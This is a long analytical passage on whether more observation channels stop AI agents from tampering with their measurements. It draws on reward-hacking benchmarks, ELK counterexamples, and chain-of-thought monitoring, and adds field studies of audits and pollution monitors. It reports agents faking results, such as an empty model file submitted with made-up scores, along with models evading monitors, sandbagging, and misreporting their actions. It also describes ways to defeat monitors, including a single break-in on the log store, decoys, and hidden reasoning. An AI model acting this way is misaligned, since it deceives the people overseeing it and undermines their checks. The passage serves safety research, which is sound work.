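An agent can also manipulate the person who reads the channels. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write stories about AI systems with profit targets. In one story, the system has two months to earn $5 billion and decides to fake it. It builds a copy of the bank's website, invents a network of transactions and sends the auditor a phishing email to pass the copy off as genuine. The real website still shows the true balance, but the auditor doesn't look there. Adding channels does little to prevent this, because the reader decides which ones to consult and believe.

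### How many channels are enough?

A supporter of richer observation could reply that forgery takes effort, and that with enough channels honest work becomes the easier way to look good. The illustrative model below tests this reply with invented numbers.

An agent receives a reward of 10 if every channel looks right and nothing otherwise. Honest work costs it 6 and always passes, so it earns 4. Faking costs 0.5 per channel, and each forgery passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With n channels, faking therefore earns on average

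10 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.5 × n.

Faking earns more than honest work with up to four channels but less with five, where it earns 3.40. In terms of the error-advantage condition, each new channel lowers the apparent return of faking without changing that of honest work. So adding channels can remove the incentive to fake, at least while channels never make mistakes.

Real channels sometimes give wrong results. A test can fail because a server was slow, and a camera can fog up. If each channel wrongly fails honest work 5% of the time, honest work earns 10 × 0.95ⁿ − 6 with n channels, and that amount shrinks with each channel added.

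| Channels | Honest work, no false alarms | Honest work, 5% false alarms | Faking each channel separately | Faking all with one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.15 | 4.56 | 8.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.74 | 3.40 | 8.50 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 8.50 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 8.50 |
| 10 | 4.00 | −0.01 | −1.51 | 8.50 |

With false alarms, honest work earns more than faking only once there are eight channels, and by then it is barely worth doing. At ten channels its return is negative, and the agent does best to stay idle. The developer therefore needs eight or nine channels to make honest work the agent's best option.

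Harder tasks can close even that gap, so that no number of channels leads the agent to do the work. Suppose honest work costs 8 and everything else stays the same. Honest work then loses money with five or more channels, while faking is still profitable with as many as eight. With nine or more, neither is profitable.

It helps if the evaluator overlooks one bad reading. The original task then needs nine channels instead of eight, because the rule also helps the forger, but honest work remains worth doing. With ten channels, honest work earns 3.14 and faking earns 2.36. The harder task also becomes possible, but it needs twelve channels.

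All of these figures are for an agent that must defeat the channels one at a time. If one break-in gives it control of them all, faking earns 8.5 however many channels there are. This could happen when every camera feeds the same recorder, or when the agent has an administrator's password for the machine that stores the logs. Decoys often have the same effect without any break-in, since a convincing fake diamond takes no more work to make for twenty cameras than for two. Extra channels then do harm, because they add false alarms for honest work without making faking any harder.

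How well the channels protect the evaluator therefore depends less on their number than on whether the agent has to defeat them separately, what each forgery costs and how often honest work sets off an alarm. One good channel can replace five weak ones. In the version without false alarms, a single channel is enough if forging it costs more than 5 or if forgeries pass less than 45% of the time.

The model is probably too favorable to the developer in one respect, because it holds the effort needed for a forgery fixed. An agent in training may need thousands of attempts to find a trick, but once training has reinforced it, the agent can repeat it on the next task with almost no effort.

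### China's air monitors

Measuring instruments needed protection from people with a stake in the readings long before AI agents existed. *Monitoring Systems*, a chapter of a security textbook, contrasts a bank vault's alarm, which is well protected against outsiders, with a utility meter, which usually sits on the premises of a customer who gains from a wrong reading. An AI agent is in a similar position to the customer when it works in the same folder as its own logs and tests.

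Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution readings, and a day counted as a "blue-sky day" if pollution stayed under a cut-off. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily reports from 2001 to 2010 of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across. Weather and traffic should not cause a sudden break in the distribution of readings right at the cut-off, so a break there suggests that someone adjusted the numbers. About half of the cities had such a break. Suspicious reports also tended to fall on days when the anomaly was hardest to detect, which is consistent with cities responding to the risk of exposure.

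China later automated its air pollution monitoring, and cities switched on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used those dates in 654 regression discontinuity designs, which compare readings just before and just after a switch. The air itself should not change on the day the monitoring does, so an abrupt jump points to how people had measured or reported pollution. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that residents had believed the old figures and protected themselves too little.

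Some of the 35% jump may not be due to cheating. The comparison captures everything that changed at the switch, and the new equipment may read higher than the old for innocent reasons. Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information both biased and imperfect, so some of the error may have been honest. But a jump this large, together with the break at the cut-off, makes it hard to believe that the cities had simply reported what they measured.

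Automation mattered because it reduced the control that the officials being judged had over the figures. Adding stations under the old system would have given the same officials more numbers to adjust, much like connecting more cameras to one recorder. Automation doesn't stop decoys, however, since a city could spray water around a monitoring station and leave the air everywhere else as dirty as before.

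### Agents within reach of their own tests

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied how often AI agents take such opportunities. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek realistic multi-step tasks in a closed environment where they could run commands and edit files. The instructions did not mention monitoring, but software logged every command and file access, and a program outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct results.

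Thaman sorts the exploits into six categories, including tampering, such as editing a verification script, and copying answers from files the agent was not supposed to use. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and test a machine-learning model. It read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never opens the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up performance figures. The script still worked as written, so by the distinction above this was a decoy.

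The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards. One would expect this gap if reinforcement learning teaches agents to exploit their tests, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

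Hardening the environment, for example by removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%), and the agents solved just as many tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add channels, since the hardening took little effort and no new theory. But models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions, which fits the commenter's expectation that honest work would get harder while tampering stayed easy.

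The exact rates deserve little weight because the samples were small, at 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks per model, and newer systems have overtaken all 13 models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had acted largely to learn how the scorer worked.

### Looking for the tampering inside the model

Developers can also try to detect forgeries that they fail to prevent. To predict accurately what a covered camera will show, the AI system in the SmartVault needs some internal record that the camera is covered. ARC calls the problem of getting such facts out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

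Developers can ask the model, but they can check its answers only in cases where people know the truth. A model that reports what it has worked out and a model that reports what a person watching the video would believe give the same answers in all those cases. They differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the developer needs the answer. Friedl et al. (2026) have since defined ELK precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

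ARC's follow-up proposes detecting tampering by examining why a model makes its predictions. Researchers would first collect cases in which nobody tampered and work out from the model's internals why it predicts a picture of the diamond. The normal reason is roughly that light reflects off a diamond that has stayed where it was. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, they would check whether the same reason explains it. If a robber has swapped in a replica, the reason is different, even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. The idea is appealing because it covers both forgeries and decoys. But ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" when it proposed this, and it warned that finding explanations for a real model might prove impossible.

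Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on these ideas in 2023. They built four text datasets, each with several measurements of one hidden fact.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" change the contents of a list | The contents' greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description | The diamond is still in the list |
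| Generated stories | A story about an AI system's plan to meet a profit target | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The money is really there |
| Text properties | A passage of text and a list of conditional editing rules | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions or references to films | The last condition holds |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, an attempted solution and five to ten tests | The result of each test | The solution is correct |

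Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always correct, and a broader untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong. In the diamond dataset, the trusted programs use 29 kinds of simple action that can't make the measurements wrong. The untrusted programs add 76 more, including ones that replace the vault with a fake or rewrite Python's print function. The training data held 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and in 10% of the untrusted programs all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. The researchers didn't train the detection methods on the true answers for the untrusted part, but they did use those answers to score the results and choose which methods to present.

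This split imitates a plausible history for a real AI system. The system first learns by copying people, whose actions other people can follow, and then learns by reinforcement to act in ways that nobody fully understands. Developers would know that the early data contains no tampering, but would have to guess whether the later data does.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector. Given two cases in which every measurement looks good, one real and one fake, the detector should give the real one the higher score. The benchmark score is the fraction of pairs it ranks correctly, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. To set an upper bound, they trained other detectors with the true answers.

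One of their more successful methods uses the disagreements that arise between channels when tampering only partly works, such as when one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty shelf. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise these disagreements from the model's internal activity, then applied it to cases in which every measurement looked good. If the model's internal activity is similar when tampering succeeds and when it fails, the classifier will detect both. A channel could then be useful even if the agent can forge it, provided that forgeries sometimes fail and leave the channels inconsistent.

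On the generated stories, this method gave the best results but was still far from perfect, while a detector trained with true answers was nearly perfect. Some simpler methods did worse than guessing there because they ranked the fakes above the real successes. On the text properties, the method clearly beat simple baselines but did worse than a detector trained with true answers. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines, but Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap as wide in one place and nearly closed in another. On function correctness, the dataset closest to everyday practice, no method did much better than the simplest baselines, and even detectors trained with true answers did poorly.

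Part of the trouble lay in the underlying models. The benchmark scored how well they predicted whether every measurement would look good, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They scored 0.93 on the diamonds and 0.91 on the stories, but only 0.80 on function correctness and 0.75 on the text properties. A model that can't predict the measurements may not represent the fact behind them either. In those last two datasets, disagreement between measurements is also weak evidence of tampering. For example, a program with an innocent bug passes some tests and fails others. The results therefore don't show whether the methods are weak or the datasets imitate tampering poorly. The models also had at most seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

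Roger and colleagues think a reliable tampering detector would help a great deal. A person who can't follow how an AI system runs a power plant could still judge it by the electricity it generates, as long as the system hasn't hacked the meters. But the detection method needs examples of tampering that partly failed, and an agent in training has a strong incentive to stop producing them. They suggest that people could stage such examples, or developers could train a separate copy of the agent to tamper carelessly in a safe environment.

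The researchers wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, so these experiments involved no pressure to evade the detector, which they name as a limitation. If a developer rewards an agent for satisfying the detector, the detector becomes another channel that the agent can learn to fool. This is one reason to keep some sensors out of training.

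## Channels kept out of the training signal

A held-out channel is one that developers use to check an AI system but keep out of its training signal. Machine-learning researchers already treat test data this way, because a model can score well on problems it has seen before. Holding out some sensors answers part of the tampering objection. Training increases apparent return, as measured by the rewarded channels. Forging footage from a camera that doesn't affect the reward won't increase apparent return, so training creates no direct pressure to forge it.

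Consider again the agent that has to forge each channel separately. Without false alarms, honest work was the better option for the agent when five channels were rewarded, but not when four were. Suppose the developer removes the fifth channel from the reward and uses it only for checking. Training then selects an agent that fakes the other four. Forging the fifth would take extra effort and add no reward, so the agent doesn't do it, and the developer can see from that channel that something is wrong.

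Holding a channel out therefore has a drawback. In this example, the fifth channel prevented the faking when it was part of the reward, but once held out it can only be used to detect the faking, and someone then has to decide what to do about it.

### Three proposals and their counterexamples

Several researchers responded to the report on eliciting latent knowledge by proposing ways to catch a system that fools the SmartVault's cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates their ideas and describes situations in which each would fail.

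ARC wants a model that truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and the model learns from a person's answers to the same questions. One proposal is to install a second set of sensors, such as microphones or seismographs, without asking the model to predict their readings. Developers would show these readings to the person before she answers, so she could notice tampering that the cameras missed.

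The model may still learn to imitate an evaluator who sees every sensor, including those kept out of training. It would predict all the sensor readings and answer with what she would conclude from them. To do this it has to infer that the extra sensors exist, but it might detect them in the vault or infer their positions from what the developers have done before. Even if it is uncertain that a sensor exists, it can predict what the sensor would show and assume that she sees it. ARC thinks this might take little more computation than imitating someone who sees only the cameras. The model's answers would then be wrong whenever something fooled every sensor at once, and an agent rewarded on those answers would gain by fooling them all.

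Developers have some defence because they control the training data. If all of it predates the new sensors and omits the developers' own past actions, little in it would lead the system to account for those particular sensors. Hiding the possibility of such sensors is much harder, because a model that has learned a lot about human society will also have learned that people can build microphones.

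Another proposal is to predict what sensors would show in places where nobody has installed them. Developers would place real sensors at random positions and angles, record their readings, and train a predictor to turn a sensor's description into its reading. They could then request predicted views from thousands of other places and show a person the ones most likely to expose a trick. Forging every possible view seems much harder than forging one.

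But every training example describes a sensor that someone really built. If the predictor can distinguish sensors that exist from ones that don't, training has never tested it on the second kind. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, it may predict what happens in a world where somebody typed a false description into the records, which is mostly evidence that something odd is going on in the laboratory. ARC considers it quite plausible that this is the most natural behaviour for a predictor with a good model of the world, because the intended answer requires reasoning about a situation which that model rules out. Forcing the predictor to assume that the sensor exists could also produce very strange predictions.

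One suggested repair is to film the vault without a microphone, then install one and train the predictor to produce the microphone's recordings from the earlier film. A predictor that treats an absent microphone as a working one would do best on these examples. But the predictor might also learn to reproduce whatever procedure the developers used to make the examples, which is not the same as predicting what a microphone would have recorded.

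Even a correct prediction of what the hypothetical sensor would show might be useless. If the agent searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, it would have found that sensor too, and the correct prediction would be a forged reading. In ARC's extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of cracking and make a yolk.

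The remaining proposal is to investigate afterwards. Someone who believes the diamond is safe could ask another AI system to design an experiment that would prove them wrong, perhaps by explaining how to build an X-ray machine and look inside. This fails if the agent has corrupted the machinery that carries out the experiment, or has corrupted the instruments that record the result beyond repair. The investigators could instead use the agent's own sensors and motors, which it presumably needs in working order. But by then the agent may have built other tools, or it may be storing the information it needs in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video.

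Running an experiment to detect tampering can also introduce it. An AI system that has to find evidence of foul play could stage some. If it can do so as easily in an untouched vault as in a robbed one, the evidence doesn't show whether the vault had already been robbed. Developers could allow only steps simple enough for a person to understand fully, but then a human experimenter would be up against a very capable manipulator.

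Exposing an existing forgery ought to take fewer steps than staging one from scratch, so developers could treat a vault as suspicious when a short experiment produces alarming evidence. In ARC's counterexample to this test, an agent can spend 10N + 100 steps on a forgery that takes N steps to undo.

| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |
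| 5,100 | 500 |

The quickest way to produce alarming evidence in an untouched vault is to stage a simple forgery, which takes about 200 steps. If a simple forgery is already there, exposing it takes only ten steps, so the test catches it. After 2,100 steps of tampering, the robbed vault looks as safe as the untouched one. After 5,100 steps, it looks safer than the untouched one, and more tampering makes it look even safer.

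ARC puts the reversal at 1,100 steps, apparently by mistake. Undoing that forgery takes 100 steps, still fewer than the 200 needed for a simple forgery. The reversal also requires the agent to have somehow blocked the 200-step route in the vault it robbed. Otherwise the two vaults look equally safe, which is still enough to defeat the test.

Developers might do better to interrupt the agent partway, or to look for steps that successful tampering shares with clumsy tampering. The detector that Roger and colleagues trained on disagreements between measurements depends on a similar hope. ARC replies that some tampering may be brittle, so that a small change produces no tampering. For example, an agent could install a device that stores a short code computed from the agent's next 50,000 actions and cuts the agent's power if it departs from them. No slightly different sequence of actions would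 then produce a failed attempt that people could recognise.

### Possible failures and likely ones

ARC says of these stories, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible." It did not estimate their probability, and it doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample. ARC was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes one. For a developer who needs a check for the next training run, the tiny machines hardly matter, but an agent that notices an extra log file is a realistic worry.

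Defenders of held-out sensors have a good reply to ARC's counterexample, which works because the extra readings reach the training signal through the person's answers. If developers also withhold the readings from her, and compare them with the rewarded channels only afterwards, the readings no longer affect the training signal. Forging only the rewarded channels then gets the agent exactly as much reward as forging everything, so it gains nothing by tampering with the held-out camera, even if it knows precisely where the camera is. If the extra forgery uses any time or material that the agent could spend on something rewarded, forging everything gets it less reward.

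The reply works only if fooling the held-out channel takes extra effort. A screen placed far enough in front of two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if only one counts towards the reward. Adding more rewarded cameras can make this worse, because it pushes the agent towards a decoy such as a fake diamond, which fools the held-out camera too. A held-out channel is therefore most useful when it measures something that the rewarded channels don't, such as weight.

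The reply also addresses only the pressure to deceive that comes from the reward. An agent that had acquired aims beyond its reward might have its own reasons to deceive the owner, as a thief does.

### Keeping the runs that pass

A held-out reading offers protection only if someone acts on it. But if developers discard the training runs that fail the check, they select for whatever makes a run pass, and a forgery thorough enough to cover the held-out channel passes just as well as honest work.

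How much this matters depends partly on how often the developer tries again. Suppose a run can end in honest work, a partial forgery that the held-out channel exposes, or a complete forgery that passes. The developer doesn't know whether the task is easy or hard for the agent and thinks the two equally likely. The percentages are invented.

| | Honest work | Partial forgery | Complete forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
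| Easy task | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Hard task | 5% | 90% | 5% |

If the first run passes, the chance that it is a complete forgery is about 6%. If one run fails and the next passes, the chance is 27%. After two failures it is 46%, and it approaches 50% with more failures. The chance rises because each failure is evidence that the task is hard, and on a hard task half of the runs that pass are forgeries. A pass that follows failures is therefore weaker evidence of genuine work, even though the channel is as accurate as before.

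In practice, developers study what went wrong and change the data or the reward before training again. If they keep making changes until the held-out channel matches the others, they are training against that channel by hand.

Still, this pressure is far weaker than that of a reward, because a decision to keep or discard a run carries at most one bit of information from the channel, whereas a reward can act on every episode of training. A held-out channel probably becomes less reliable gradually. Developers can slow this decline by treating a failure as a reason to rethink the method, and by keeping further channels that they consult only once a system has passed the earlier ones.

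OpenAI recently faced a decision of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. Withholding the model seems clearly better than releasing it, but if a successor passes the same tests, that will be somewhat weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been.

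### Written reasoning

The most important held-out channel in current use is probably the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer or act. If developers reward only the answers and actions, the model has no direct incentive to make the reasoning look good. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, the reasoning may then contain things that training penalises in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag an action for blocking or closer review.

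In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers describe monitoring a coding agent's reasoning during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. An ordinary language model that read the agent's reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. However, training an agent against a reasoning monitor can remove the signs of cheating from its reasoning without stopping the cheating.

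OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under its guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress, and to keep unalterable records of agent activity.

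Companies have accidentally broken the rule that graders should not see a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI, where graders saw the reasoning during part of the training of several models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. Anthropic exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the error went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents at the company.

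OpenAI found no sign that its own accident had done harm. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. For example, if a model mentioned power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the aims while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this general kind at perhaps 3%.

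Training can still affect a model's reasoning indirectly when graders don't see it. Developers sometimes train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote, and the new model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewards for polished answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

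### When the reasoning becomes easier to control

The defenders' argument that an unrewarded forgery isn't worth the effort fits written reasoning well as long as forging it takes a lot of effort, which it did until recently. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities in which 13 models had to solve problems while following instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. They did so in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully.

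By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

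OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and it rates Astra as better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good news if the flags are equally reliable for both models, but if the flagging relied partly on their reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

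The decline could have happened without anyone training against the reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it does write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. They call the measures imperfect but expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as capabilities grow. On this account, a held-out channel can deteriorate even if developers keep it entirely out of the reward, because a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning may leave no trace of how it did it.

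Developers might have to train the reasoning deliberately to keep it informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how informative it is about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, the method improved monitorability in all three. But it gives up the strict separation between the reasoning and the reward. Reasoning that predicts an action well could also still leave out the motive for it, so the result is encouraging but doesn't settle whether the channel would expose a model that had something to hide.

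OpenAI now uses monitorability to help decide which models advance. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes measuring it during training and before deployment, with a safety review between stages. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed that the criteria for crossing a first industry-wide capability threshold should focus on how well developers can monitor the models.

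When developers use a held-out channel, such as a model's reasoning, to choose which models to keep, the effect depends on what they select for. If they keep the models whose reasoning looks innocent, they favour models that hide things. But if they give models an opportunity to misbehave and keep those whose reasoning reveals any misbehaviour, they favour openness, at least in situations that resemble the test.

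## Consequences that no channel records

Even a channel that no agent can forge contains only what it has recorded by the time the evaluator makes a judgment. Some of what people care about is recorded too late or never. An evaluator with no evidence about some feature of the work will usually assume the same thing about it whatever the agent did, so the feature doesn't affect how the evaluator ranks one piece of work against another. Training then gives the agent no reason to look after that feature, and the agent can neglect it without hiding anything.

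### Four kinds of blind spot

Some effects come after the evaluator has made a judgment. A client can rate an AI adviser's choice of pension fund today but won't know for thirty years how the fund did. Even a complete recording of the conversation can't show the outcome, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

Other effects fall outside the area that the instruments cover. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this a "scope" misspecification, in which a reward measures the right things over a restricted domain. For example, if developers judge a traffic-light controller by speeds on the main road, it could raise those speeds by holding cars in the side streets. More sensors would reveal this, but wherever the developers stopped installing them, the streets beyond would still be unmeasured.

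Evaluators also can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If a patient recovers after taking a drug that an AI system recommended, a camera can show the recovery but not whether the patient would have recovered without the drug. A system that gets credit for recoveries can score well by recommending the drug to patients who would have recovered anyway. Developers can sometimes test the alternative, for example by restarting a coding task from the same files without the agent's change. They can't do this with a patient, although a randomised trial can estimate the drug's average effect over many patients.

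Finally, the evaluator may see the evidence but lack the skill to judge it, like someone who reads a mathematical proof in full but can't check it. This differs from overlooking a flawed step among other evidence, because such a reader could study the step at length and still accept it.

### When measuring one task starves another

New channels usually close only some of these gaps, and this can make the work worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem through a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

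In the most relevant version of their model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. The principal pays a fixed fee plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. Without a bonus, the agent will still do a certain amount of work for the fee and divide it as the principal asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder will work ten hours for a flat fee, and the job is worth the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. The owner asks for an even split and gets a job worth 25. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, an hour of speed pays more than an hour of care. The builder then spends all ten hours on speed, and the job is worth nothing. They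 prove that when a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form has no bonus for the measured task, however accurately the owner can measure it.

A flat fee has no exact counterpart in AI training, because a system that receives the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. Developers can come close by penalising a model during reinforcement learning for drifting from its earlier behaviour. This protects habits the model picked up from human examples, including some that no evaluator can check, but it also limits what training can improve.

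The builder abandons care completely because nothing rewards it. In a milder case, with invented numbers, a coding agent has ten hours to divide between adding features and keeping the code easy to maintain. Each task's true value is three times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value. At first the evaluator notices a third of each task's value. The developer then adds tests that make the features' value fully visible.

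| | Hours on features | Hours on maintainability | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both one-third visible | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Features fully visible | 9 | 1 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Both fully visible | 5 | 5 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The tests are accurate and nobody tampers with them. They cut the evaluator's error from 8.9 to 2, yet the work gets worse. The evaluator originally underrated both tasks equally, so the agent balanced them correctly, and the tests upset that balance. The tests might also encourage the agent to work longer, but at the new split it would need to work 12.5 hours to restore the original true return.

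Work on a measured task can also make an unmeasured one easier, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the principal should then reward the measured task more strongly. An agent that has to understand a program thoroughly to pass its tests may find it easier to write clear code as well. When tasks compete for a worker's effort, they recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly train one agent hard on passing tests and leave the structure of the program to a second agent that has had little reinforcement learning.

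### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad things can get if an agent keeps optimising a reward that omits something people value. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so the agent can't increase every attribute at once.

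Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources on something the reward includes.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is one. Choose any level of true return, however low. Optimisation will eventually push the world below that level if

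- the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum;
- the reward stays the same, and the agent pushes it as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true return is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the system at first raises the total, because those two are scarce. If it trades the attributes evenly, the total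 climbs to 20, with each at 5, and a developer who checked at that point would be pleased. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are at zero, for a total of 14.1.

The same example partly supports richer observation. If no attribute can fall below zero, complete optimisation yields a total of 10 when the reward covers one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four, so every added channel helps. If well-being could instead fall without limit and free more resources as it fell, covering three of the four attributes would still end in ruin. The harm from omitting an attribute therefore depends heavily on how far that attribute can fall. The theorem also assumes that optimisation never stops, whereas real training does, so it is better read as a warning about the direction of change than as a forecast.

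Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every attribute omitted from the reward unchanged. The agent then can't do harm through those attributes, but developers would have to prevent side effects on things they may not have listed. The second is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals to cover whichever attributes matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the reward. But the scheme assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes the reward leaves out, so it works for things that are hard to write into a reward but not for things that nobody can observe.

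### Audited roads and monitored air

Field studies of people under partial observation give some idea of how large these effects are. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that government auditors would check their project. The others kept the usual audit risk of about 4%. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials who stole risked public disgrace.

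Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, while surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. He compared the cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent. Audits reduced the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes experiments of this kind.

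Project officials also gave more jobs to members of their own families. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another, and J-PAL points out that nepotism is harder for an audit to detect than missing gravel. The favouritism hurt villagers who wanted the work, but it didn't cancel the benefit of the audits, which led villages to put more of the materials they paid for into the roads.

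Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied American air monitors that sample particle pollution one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013, he found that pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor stopped operating. Cities were also 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less.

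Zou's evidence from retired monitors suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to other days, so this isn't quite displacement. Monitoring made the air slightly cleaner, but only on monitored days, which is why the official record overstated the improvement.

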